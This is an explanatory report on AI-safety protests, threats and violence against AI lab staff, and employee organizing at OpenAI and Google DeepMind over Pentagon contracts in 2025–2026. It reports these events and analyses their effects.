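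Samin had spoken to Reichstadter before the fast and concluded that he was acting mainly because it felt right, which Samin called "vibe-protesting." Reichstadter's own words partly support this. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, he said he could not live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster." But he also modeled his strategy on the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama. He said the arrests of 5,000 schoolchildren there had changed how the whole country saw segregation. Unlike the Birmingham marchers, who numbered in the thousands and had a large organized movement behind them, Reichstadter mostly sat alone.

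Finally, Samin objected to the demand for a conditional pause. He argued that the other major companies were very unlikely to stop unless the US government made them, so DeepMind's promise would never take effect. He suggested that Trazzi instead ask Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Trazzi thought DeepMind might grant his original request, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. Another participant, who was skeptical of hunger strikes, thought this made the demand clever, because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by agreeing and the campaign would gain a great deal of publicity.

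Trazzi offered to return to the argument at the end of the year. He followed up with the documentary, released on January 8, 2026. The film cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees, and Trazzi later reported 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is an average of less than two minutes per view for a film of about 22 minutes, so most viewers saw only a small part of it. He still judged it a success because of what Hassabis said less than two weeks after its release.

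### Hassabis's remark at Davos

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in building larger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and let society adjust, if all his major competitors, in every country, agreed to it. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

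"I think so," Hassabis replied. He said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate on the final steps toward artificial general intelligence, perhaps through an international body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees," at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment."

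On the funding page, Trazzi wrote that Hassabis "said he would pause if everyone else also pauses," which overstates his answer. Chang had asked whether he would *advocate* a pause, and Hassabis said he thought so, but he did not promise that DeepMind would halt anything. His condition was also stricter than Trazzi's. Trazzi had asked for a halt once the other major companies agreed, while Hassabis wanted the whole world to agree on at least some standards. Many AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis for being open to a conditional pause, but he did not make the commitment Trazzi had demanded.

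Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say," because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Samin's complaint about the demand was similar. Wright's point also supports the view of the participant who had called the demand clever because accepting it would require little.

Trazzi's case for crediting the film depends on the timing and on comments from his friends at DeepMind. He assumed the comments meant that "the video was watched internally," and wrote that they had put pressure on Hassabis or led to the journalist's question. Neither Chang nor Hassabis mentioned a hunger strike or a film in the exchange that Wright quotes. Chang's question closely resembles Trazzi's request, and she, or someone who helped her prepare, may have come across it. But a conditional pause is also a natural question when every lab says that it cannot stop alone.

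Hassabis's earlier statements weaken the claim. He had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Amodei, two years before the hunger strike. In the interview, he presented the CERN idea as one he had long held. Before leaving for Davos, he told Semafor in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that it might be good if AI progressed more slowly, since there was so much left to think through. Trazzi had chosen his demand partly because Hassabis's past statements suggested he would accept it. That was a sensible choice for a campaigner, but it makes it hard to argue that the campaign changed Hassabis's mind.

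Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis said that same week that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Amodei had ignored Reichstadter's 30-day fast outside Anthropic's headquarters, which the film also covered, and nobody seems to have credited Reichstadter with Amodei's answer. Even Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, suggested at Davos that the spread of AI might have to slow down to prevent civil unrest. The mood at the meeting explains Hassabis's remark at least as well as the film does.

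The strike and the film may be part of why he was asked the question, but there is no good evidence that they changed his answer.

Hassabis went further in July 2026, when he proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the body discovered major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown. This is closer to Samin's advice to bring in the government than to Trazzi's original request. Semafor links his proposal to a recent call by AI researchers for an international slowdown, not to the hunger strikes.

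Trazzi did not treat the Davos remark as a commitment, and two months later he marched through San Francisco to ask for one.

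## Threats and violence, and their effect on contact with staff

About seven weeks after Guido Reichstadter ended his fast outside Anthropic, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors because it feared an attack by Sam Kirchner, who had founded Stop AI with Reichstadter. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a suspect who had posted in both PauseAI's and Stop AI's online forums. Both events gave employees a reason to be wary of strangers outside the office, though neither was a protest.

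### The lockdown at OpenAI, November 2025

The trouble began with a dispute inside Stop AI. That fall the group had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted it to talk less about extinction because people who get too scared "just kind of shut down." Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. Morgan writes that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, returned to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall in the head several times when he didn't get it. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me."

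Stop AI described the next few days in a public statement, much of which appears in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025). Members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. The group kept him away from its money, expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Members were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20. On Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and Kirchner gone. Stop AI also alerted security staff at the major American companies trying to build superintelligence.

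Just before 11 a.m. that Friday, police received a 911 call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. WIRED reported that a police scanner recording included the suspect's name and a claim that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI locations. OpenAI's communications team posted three pictures of him on the company's internal Slack and wrote that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to the San Francisco offices before.

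Employees had to stay inside that afternoon. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the precautions would continue during the assessment. OpenAI told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothing with its logo.

There is good evidence for the lockdown and these instructions, but much less for the threat itself. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people." Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and that when its members last spoke to him, they did not think he had a weapon or a way to get one. A fear that he might obtain a weapon may have become a report that he had bought one as the information passed from caller to dispatcher to police radio. The assault allegation comes mainly from Hall and his group,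 and no court has tested it.

Nobody attacked OpenAI's staff that day. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest for missing the hearing. In early December police were still searching for him and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. His bicycle and camping gear were missing from his home, but he had left his phone and laptop there. Friends told reporters that he had been under great stress and feared that AI would harm his sister.

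He vanished, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him again by the time Wynd Kaufmyn went on trial in 2026. Gazetteer SF reports that at her press conference she turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch, saying, "We're worried about you and we really care about you."

### The attack on Altman's home, April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on Friday, April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and set fire to an exterior gate. Less than an hour later, the suspect threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors allege that he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The attack injured no one.

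According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), officers found the defendant with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning." The document called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and purported home addresses. Prosecutors say that in it he admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him.

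The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson of both the home and the occupied office, and attempted criminal threats (SF District Attorney, *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER*, 2026). The possible state penalties range from 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026). The federal charges carry maximum sentences of 20 years for the explosives and 10 years for the unregistered firearm.

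Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had been in a mental health crisis and had not wanted to harm anyone. She called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the document prosecutors describe, but his mental state could affect the outcome.

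The police also looked for an accomplice. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to the suspect.

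On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of standing trial. His lawyers were not pursuing it for the time being (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for August 19. As of the July hearing, neither the state nor the federal case had gone to trial.

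In a second, even less clear incident, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property on the Sunday after the firebombing. Four days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that nobody knew whether Altman's home was the target.

### The suspect's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist." PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* that he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group told Goldman that none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer might write the same thing about phoning a member of Congress, though it sounds ominous after the attack.

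Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said he never had an official role or got any further in the process of joining. The server belonged to the global organization, and her own group organized elsewhere.

His contact with Stop AI was briefer. The group said that several months before the attack he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. KRDO reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

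The documented connection is that he used two forums that anyone could join. No public evidence shows that either group directed him or knew what he was planning. Stop AI's rule worked in the sense that he didn't discuss violence on its forum, but such a rule cannot stop someone from planning it elsewhere.

### What the groups and OpenAI said

Both groups condemned the attack, as they had condemned Kirchner's alleged conduct in November. PauseAI rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety. After the lockdown, PauseAI US had said that its organizers check signs and turn away any with words or images, such as blood, that could seem to suggest violence. It said they also forbid figurative language that sounds like a threat, and assign a volunteer to keep protesters from blocking the sidewalk.

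Stop AI's position was harder to defend, because Kirchner was one of its founders. Its members had reported him to the police and warned the companies they were protesting against, which an employee could reasonably take as a sign of good faith. But the group's statement about his disappearance ended with a message to Kirchner, followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on a forum post that reproduced the statement and WIRED's report called this "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear that he would hurt them.

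After the April attack, Stop AI said it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence in both word and action. Its founders had been less careful about what they said. Techdirt reproduces a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that, if people took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head." He was not announcing a plan, and he later sat outside Anthropic for a month without hurting anyone else. Still, Stop AI meets AGI developers outside their offices, and a researcher who had read the post would have good reason not to stop and talk. Reichstadter left Stop AI in 2025, but Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group in 2026.

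In a statement quoted by KRDO, OpenAI thanked the police and condemned violence against people at any lab or on any side of the argument. The company also called robust debate part of a healthy democracy, and so avoided blaming its critics for the violence. Altman asked the public to tone down the argument over AI. In response, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* asked who had made it so heated.

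Rank-and-file employees said very little in public about either event. WIRED's account of the lockdown quotes messages from the communications and security teams but does not quote anyone who spent the afternoon inside.

### Fear of strangers

Protesters who appeal to employees at the office door need them to be willing to stop, admit where they work and perhaps say what they think of it. During the lockdown, OpenAI advised employees to do the opposite. Without a badge or a logo, an engineer is hard to tell from anyone else on the street, so protesters have to guess whom to approach. The list of names and addresses in April gave people at AI companies another reason not to identify themselves to strangers, although it reportedly covered only executives and investors.

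These incidents probably made some staff more nervous, but there is no survey of employees on the subject, and no employee has said publicly that they avoided a protester because of the lockdown or the firebombing. Staff behavior outside the offices isn't clear evidence either. OpenAI staff looked away from protesters four months after the lockdown, but Anthropic staff had done the same to Reichstadter two months before the lockdown. Staff may have looked away for the same reasons people avoid eye contact with fundraisers.

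Lawful groups may suffer for what others did, because passersby are unlikely to ask which organization is protesting. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and PauseAI US had to explain after the lockdown that it had once held a protest with Kirchner. Elmore told Goldman in April that she felt "smeared" by the supposed connection to the firebombing. She expected the public to tell the groups apart as it learned more about the subject.

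### Tighter security

The evidence on this point is better, at least for OpenAI. Besides the instructions in November, its security team told staff after the April attack to expect more police around the office and not to let unauthorized people follow them through the doors. These measures make it harder to get into the building, but they don't prevent conversations on the public sidewalk. It is unclear how long the advice about badges and logos lasted. News coverage does not describe what Anthropic or Google DeepMind did after Stop AI's warning.

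Protests outside the labs continued. QuitGPT's supporters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in March 2026, and Stop AI joined a march on the labs that month. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, told Goldman after the firebombing that some members were anxious about being associated with it, but that the group would keep protesting at lab headquarters. She thought nonviolent organizing was now more important, "to give people something other than violence to do."

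Stop AI itself seems to have pulled back from the offices for a while. It held its last public event of 2025, a "Vigil for Humanity," at City Hall, where members prayed for the safety of everyone, including "the people who work at these companies." Morgan had planned to attend a later protest at OpenAI, but the group canceled it. She gives no reason, but Stop AI was reorganizing at the time, and its own turmoil may have reduced its contact with employees more than OpenAI's guards did.

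### Stigma on worried colleagues

An employee who believes that AI could kill everyone holds the same belief as the man in the security team's photographs. Colleagues might start to see that belief as a sign of instability, and a manager might treat a friendly chat with a protester as a security matter. Someone who had been thinking of circulating a petition could decide to put it off.

Some public reactions to the violence encouraged this kind of suspicion. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article and has long criticized the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath,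 warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could cause resentment.

Weiss-Blatt may be right that frightening predictions harm some vulnerable people, and Kirchner's friends say something similar about him. But that doesn't make the predictions false, and it would be a poor reason to distrust a colleague who believes them. It would also be awkward for a lab to treat fear of extinction as a warning sign when Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly acknowledged the risk.

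No one has documented a lab disciplining or shunning an employee because of the lockdown or the attack, though such treatment could easily stay hidden. Some people continued to speak out. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in an open resignation letter to colleagues that "the world is in peril." Because he was leaving, he had less to fear from disapproval than someone who planned to stay.

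In the week after the firebombing, Roon, a pseudonymous poster whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, complained that the labs were wasting public trust in AI to score minor points against each other. The complaint was about lobbying and publicity, not extinction, but it suggests that the attack had not silenced all criticism from inside the labs.

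## Military contracts in 2026: protest at OpenAI and organizing inside Google DeepMind

In early 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter to their leaders about military contracts. The US Department of Defense had demanded the right to use AI models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic already supplied the department, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to loosen those terms, and it refused. Mission Local (2026) reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk," and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that evening. Google signed a Pentagon deal in April.

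The word "lawful" did not reassure critics. Nolan (2026) explains in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that American officials can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyze it, which comes close to mass surveillance in practice.

### Who moved first at OpenAI

Workers at Google and OpenAI acted before the protesters did. In the week of the deadline, before OpenAI had announced a deal, they published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided." It asked the leaders of both companies to "stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total had passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, by the time Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open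 letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and it was near 900 by March 10, according to Fortune (2026).

Like the demand for a conditional pause, the letter asked rivals to act together, but it asked for much less. It called on two companies to refuse particular terms and did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

The letter did not stop OpenAI from making a deal with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports that Sam Altman told staff at a Friday afternoon meeting that an agreement was emerging, and the company had its deal within hours. Employees who objected had almost no time to respond. Altman said the contract respected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, so he could claim to have met the substance of the letter, though he had left Anthropic to refuse alone.

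On Friday morning, people wrote messages outside Anthropic's headquarters praising its "courage." That evening, after the announcement, they chalked American flags, references to George Orwell and demands such as "Show the contract" around OpenAI's building, along with a red line that seemed to circle it. Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* dates the first messages at OpenAI to Saturday evening, a day later than Mission Local does.

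By Monday morning, the chalk on the sidewalk also included an appeal that employees could act on without resigning: "You must speak up." Some were already speaking up. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* quotes an anonymous employee who said that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for its refusal. Many also accepted that the government needed AI to compete with China, but felt that OpenAI had rushed an important contract. That morning, Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted that he personally didn't think "this deal was worth it." He later said he was proud to work somewhere that people could speak their minds. There is no sign that the chalk prompted his post, and dozens of his colleagues had signed the letter the week before.

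On Monday night OpenAI changed the contract. According to The Information, the new terms barred the use of commercially obtained data for domestic surveillance, and Altman said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. The language he posted did not mention autonomous weapons. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly asked for independent lawyers to analyze it. At a staff meeting on Tuesday, Altman admitted that rushing the deal out had been a "mistake."

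The QuitGPT protest took place later that day, from 4 to 6 p.m., according to KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026). The protesters chanted and chalked "Quit your job!" According to Platformer, they generally felt that OpenAI's employees were complicit in something bad. The organizer in the robot mask said he had worked in tech himself and knew people at the big AI companies. "This isn't what we came to the Valley to do," he said. Security guards kept the crowd off OpenAI's property. Local News Matters spoke to protesters who knew about Monday's changes but didn't trust them.

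The protest was therefore too late to have caused the Monday amendment. The chalk came early enough to have contributed, but so did several stronger pressures. Users were uninstalling ChatGPT, Claude had reached the top of Apple's App Store, and outside observers had criticized in detail the terms that OpenAI published on Saturday. The company was clearly worried about its staff too. Fortune (2026) judged that some of Altman's posts that weekend were aimed at employees, and The Information reports that he and two colleagues tried to calm concerns inside the company. It is impossible to say how much each mattered, but the chalk probably mattered least.

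Later that week, Platformer reported that OpenAI was negotiating with the Pentagon again, because its earlier changes had failed to reassure the public. The talks followed the protest, but the few dozen protesters were a small part of a backlash that included a boycott and national news coverage.

### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the contract within days of the protest. She posted on social media that she had stepped down on "principle" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). She named surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization as "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026).

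Her complaint was partly about haste, so it was closer to what her colleagues were saying than to the protesters' slogans. One protester had called the contract "absolutely unforgivable," an objection that more deliberation would not have resolved.

She left for reasons that many of the protesters shared, but neither quotation mentions the crowd that had just shouted "Quit your job!" outside the office. The dispute inside OpenAI had given her ample reason to leave even without the protest, so her departure is the middle grade of evidence. Fortune reported on March 10 that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the contract, and she is the only one it named.

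### Alexander Turner's campaign at Google

Alexander Turner, a research scientist who spent more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team, wrote the most detailed account of organizing inside a frontier lab. He published it after leaving and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. Other people have confirmed parts of it, including the petition and the contract's terms.

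Turner's initial concern was Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon. In January 2026, federal immigration officers killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold services to the department. He wanted Google to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the issue, and he assumed that its executives had learned to withstand ordinary activism. He considered sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations, but rejected them because he thought they would be ineffective and doubted he could organize them anyway.

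He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. If ten of those people quit, that might be enough, or perhaps even one. If he is right, a hundred engineers could follow the chant outside OpenAI without changing anything.

Turner also thought a large group would be easy to break, because management would have more people to buy off. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer a few of them retention bonuses of $15 million, and the rest would no longer know who would hold firm. Activists who want a mass pledge hope instead that numbers will make people feel safe enough to act.

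The one person Turner had in mind was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had publicly criticized immigration enforcement. In 2018 he, Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind had signed a pledge not to participate in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote to Dean directly, and Dean agreed to have lunch.

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic changed the campaign's subject. On February 26, Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that Google should "stand strong with Anthropic," and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organizing through large channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately about a petition. It asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. Within a day or two it had about 250 signatures.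 The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported more than 100, presumably because it counted earlier.

In March, at Turner's request, Dean publicly signed an amicus brief, a legal filing by outsiders, supporting Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. The New York Times reported on March 18 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the signatures and partly because Google had dropped a military contract after staff protests in 2018. They worried that it might back out again. If the report is right, employees made Google a less attractive supplier for a while without changing their managers' minds, though Turner had not planned for the brief to have this effect.

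Turner also wrote a 25-page counteroffer that would require human control over targeting and ban the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. It would also set up a review body of seven senior staff. Managers could overrule this body, but a yearly report to Google's AI employees would disclose when they had. He used vacation days to write it, and experts in military and surveillance law commented on drafts.

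On March 17 Turner had lunch with Dean, who did not take up his suggestion to head the review body. On April 1 he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply. After a reminder, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner told the senior staff they could decide that Hassabis need not look at it again, but asked them to decide either way. He also offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not respond to the request or the offer.

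Managers had been telling him not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about the same issues and wouldn't accept such terms. At 11:45 p.m. one night in late April, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request and gave up any veto over lawful operations. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's had none.

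Turner resigned in June, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). He was already thinking about leaving, but believes he would have stayed a few more months if Google had refused the deal. After Google signed it, he found he could no longer work. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account.

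In a shorter article for Transformer, he wrote that Dean could have stopped the deal and probably never threatened to leave, because if he had, the contract would contain at least some binding limits. This inference is weak because Dean may have threatened to leave and failed, or argued in ways the contract doesn't show. The Pentagon was also getting similar terms from Google's competitors, so Google had reason to think it would lose the deal if it insisted on limits.

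Dean left in August, one of several prominent departures announced the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman. Nolan does not link Dean's exit to the contract. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, another leader of Gemini, to OpenAI in June. These departures are not evidence for or against Turner's theory, because a resignation can only influence a contract if management knows beforehand that the contract is the reason.

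### The letter to Pichai and the people who left

On April 27, just before the deal became public, the press reported that more than 600 Google employees had written to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that the letter asked him to "reject any classified workloads" and that some 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. Turner signed too, though he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line. A week later, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures.

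In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. This time, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. The DeepMind researcher thought many colleagues had never heard of the contract, or even of the letter against it.

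Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software. WireByte's *Google Director Resigns Over Pentagon AI Contracts, Citing Moral Concerns* (2026) reports that Mayrhofer wrote in an internal letter that management had "lost its moral compass." He also accused Google in the letter of putting AI ahead of its sustainability goals.

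Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, followed in October. She had been objecting since August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave and urged colleagues to discuss Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon had signed with Israel. A senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. She used up her sick leave and holiday before formally resigning on October 20.

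A Google employee refused to work because of a military contract, although her project, making electricity grids more efficient, had nothing to do with weapons. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she saw value in fighting from the inside but that staying had become unbearable. She attributed her decision to the war in Gaza and Google's contracts, and did not credit protesters outside the office.

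Liguori's departure led to a concession from Google. She publicized a clause that barred DeepMind staff from disparaging the company for life, and within weeks a Google executive told UK employees that Google would not enforce it against people who criticized the company after leaving. The military contracts stayed in place, but employees who resign in the future will find it easier to explain their reasons.

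Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words" and said he was "incredibly ashamed." Turner still describes him as a current employee. Kirsch did roughly what activists ask of employees who want to keep their jobs, and his case and McLaughlin's show that such criticism did not always lead to dismissal.

### The union bid

Some London employees drew a different lesson than Turner did and tried to build a larger group. They began organizing after February 2025, when Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms from its public principles. In May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal, they asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union as their representatives. Recognition could create the first union at a frontier lab. *UK-based Google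 DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind backed the bid, but the union did not say how many voted, and staff outside it could not vote.

The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old promise and create an independent ethics body. They also asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which would let engineers refuse work, as some protesters ask, without resigning. Gizmodo adds that they wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. The CWU said the campaign would include protests and "research strikes," in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

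Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service. Google and the unions disagreed about which employees the union should cover. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, says the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. A CWU officer complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides.

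As of December 1, the staff had not voted. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a ballot soon among about 1,200 employees, more than the 1,000 in earlier reports. The organizers hoped that more than half would vote and that most of them would vote yes.

Even a victory might not give them a say over military work. Steinhorn reports that management now argues the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company takes. If that view prevails, the right to refuse will depend on Google's goodwill or on the threat of a strike. The organizers believe the threat would be strong, because DeepMind's researchers are scarce and the company fears losing them. Liguori agreed that they had leverage but said, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike," so Turner's doubts about strikes remain untested.

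### Outside groups at Google

The AI protest groups have no documented role in this. Hundreds of people marched past DeepMind's London office in February, but Turner does not mention them, and his anger came from the killings in Minneapolis. He avoided talking to journalists during his campaign because he wanted change from the inside.

Other outside groups did matter. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, organized the amicus brief that Dean signed. A coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union and No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against Project Nimbus, published its own letter on February 27, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The coalition asked Google, Amazon and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's demands and to disclose more about their work for immigration agencies. The CWU and Unite are also outside groups, but they act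 for employees who have joined them, and UK law gives them a procedure for forcing Google to respond.

In November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let a separate union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including the one in King's Cross (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). In 2023, PauseAI's volunteers had planned to reach the same employees from the pavement.

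Turner's attempt to recruit prominent allies went badly. At a conference in Paris, he asked Stuart Russell, who would later testify at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, to make a public statement. Russell, speaking from the stage, called the pressure on Anthropic an "extortion racket," and the association he helps lead promised to poll its members on a statement of support. By Turner's account, the association never held the poll and gave lack of time as one of its reasons.

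### What a contract, a deadline and a rival provided

Google's employees signed more petitions and letters than OpenAI's, over a longer period, but won less in the contract. One likely reason is that OpenAI's deal was more public. OpenAI announced it, published some of the terms and depended on customers who could easily delete its app, so it faced pressure from staff, users and legal critics at once. Google told its employees almost nothing about its deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Nolan it was "disappointing" that Google's deal had received less public attention even though its terms looked weaker.

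At both companies, though, the dispute drew in employees whom a call to stop AI might have put off. A person could sign the joint letter while considering extinction science fiction and continuing to improve Gemini. The company could also grant the request by itself, which it could not do with a demand to ban superintelligence. People can also argue over a contract's wording and amend it, as OpenAI did within three days.

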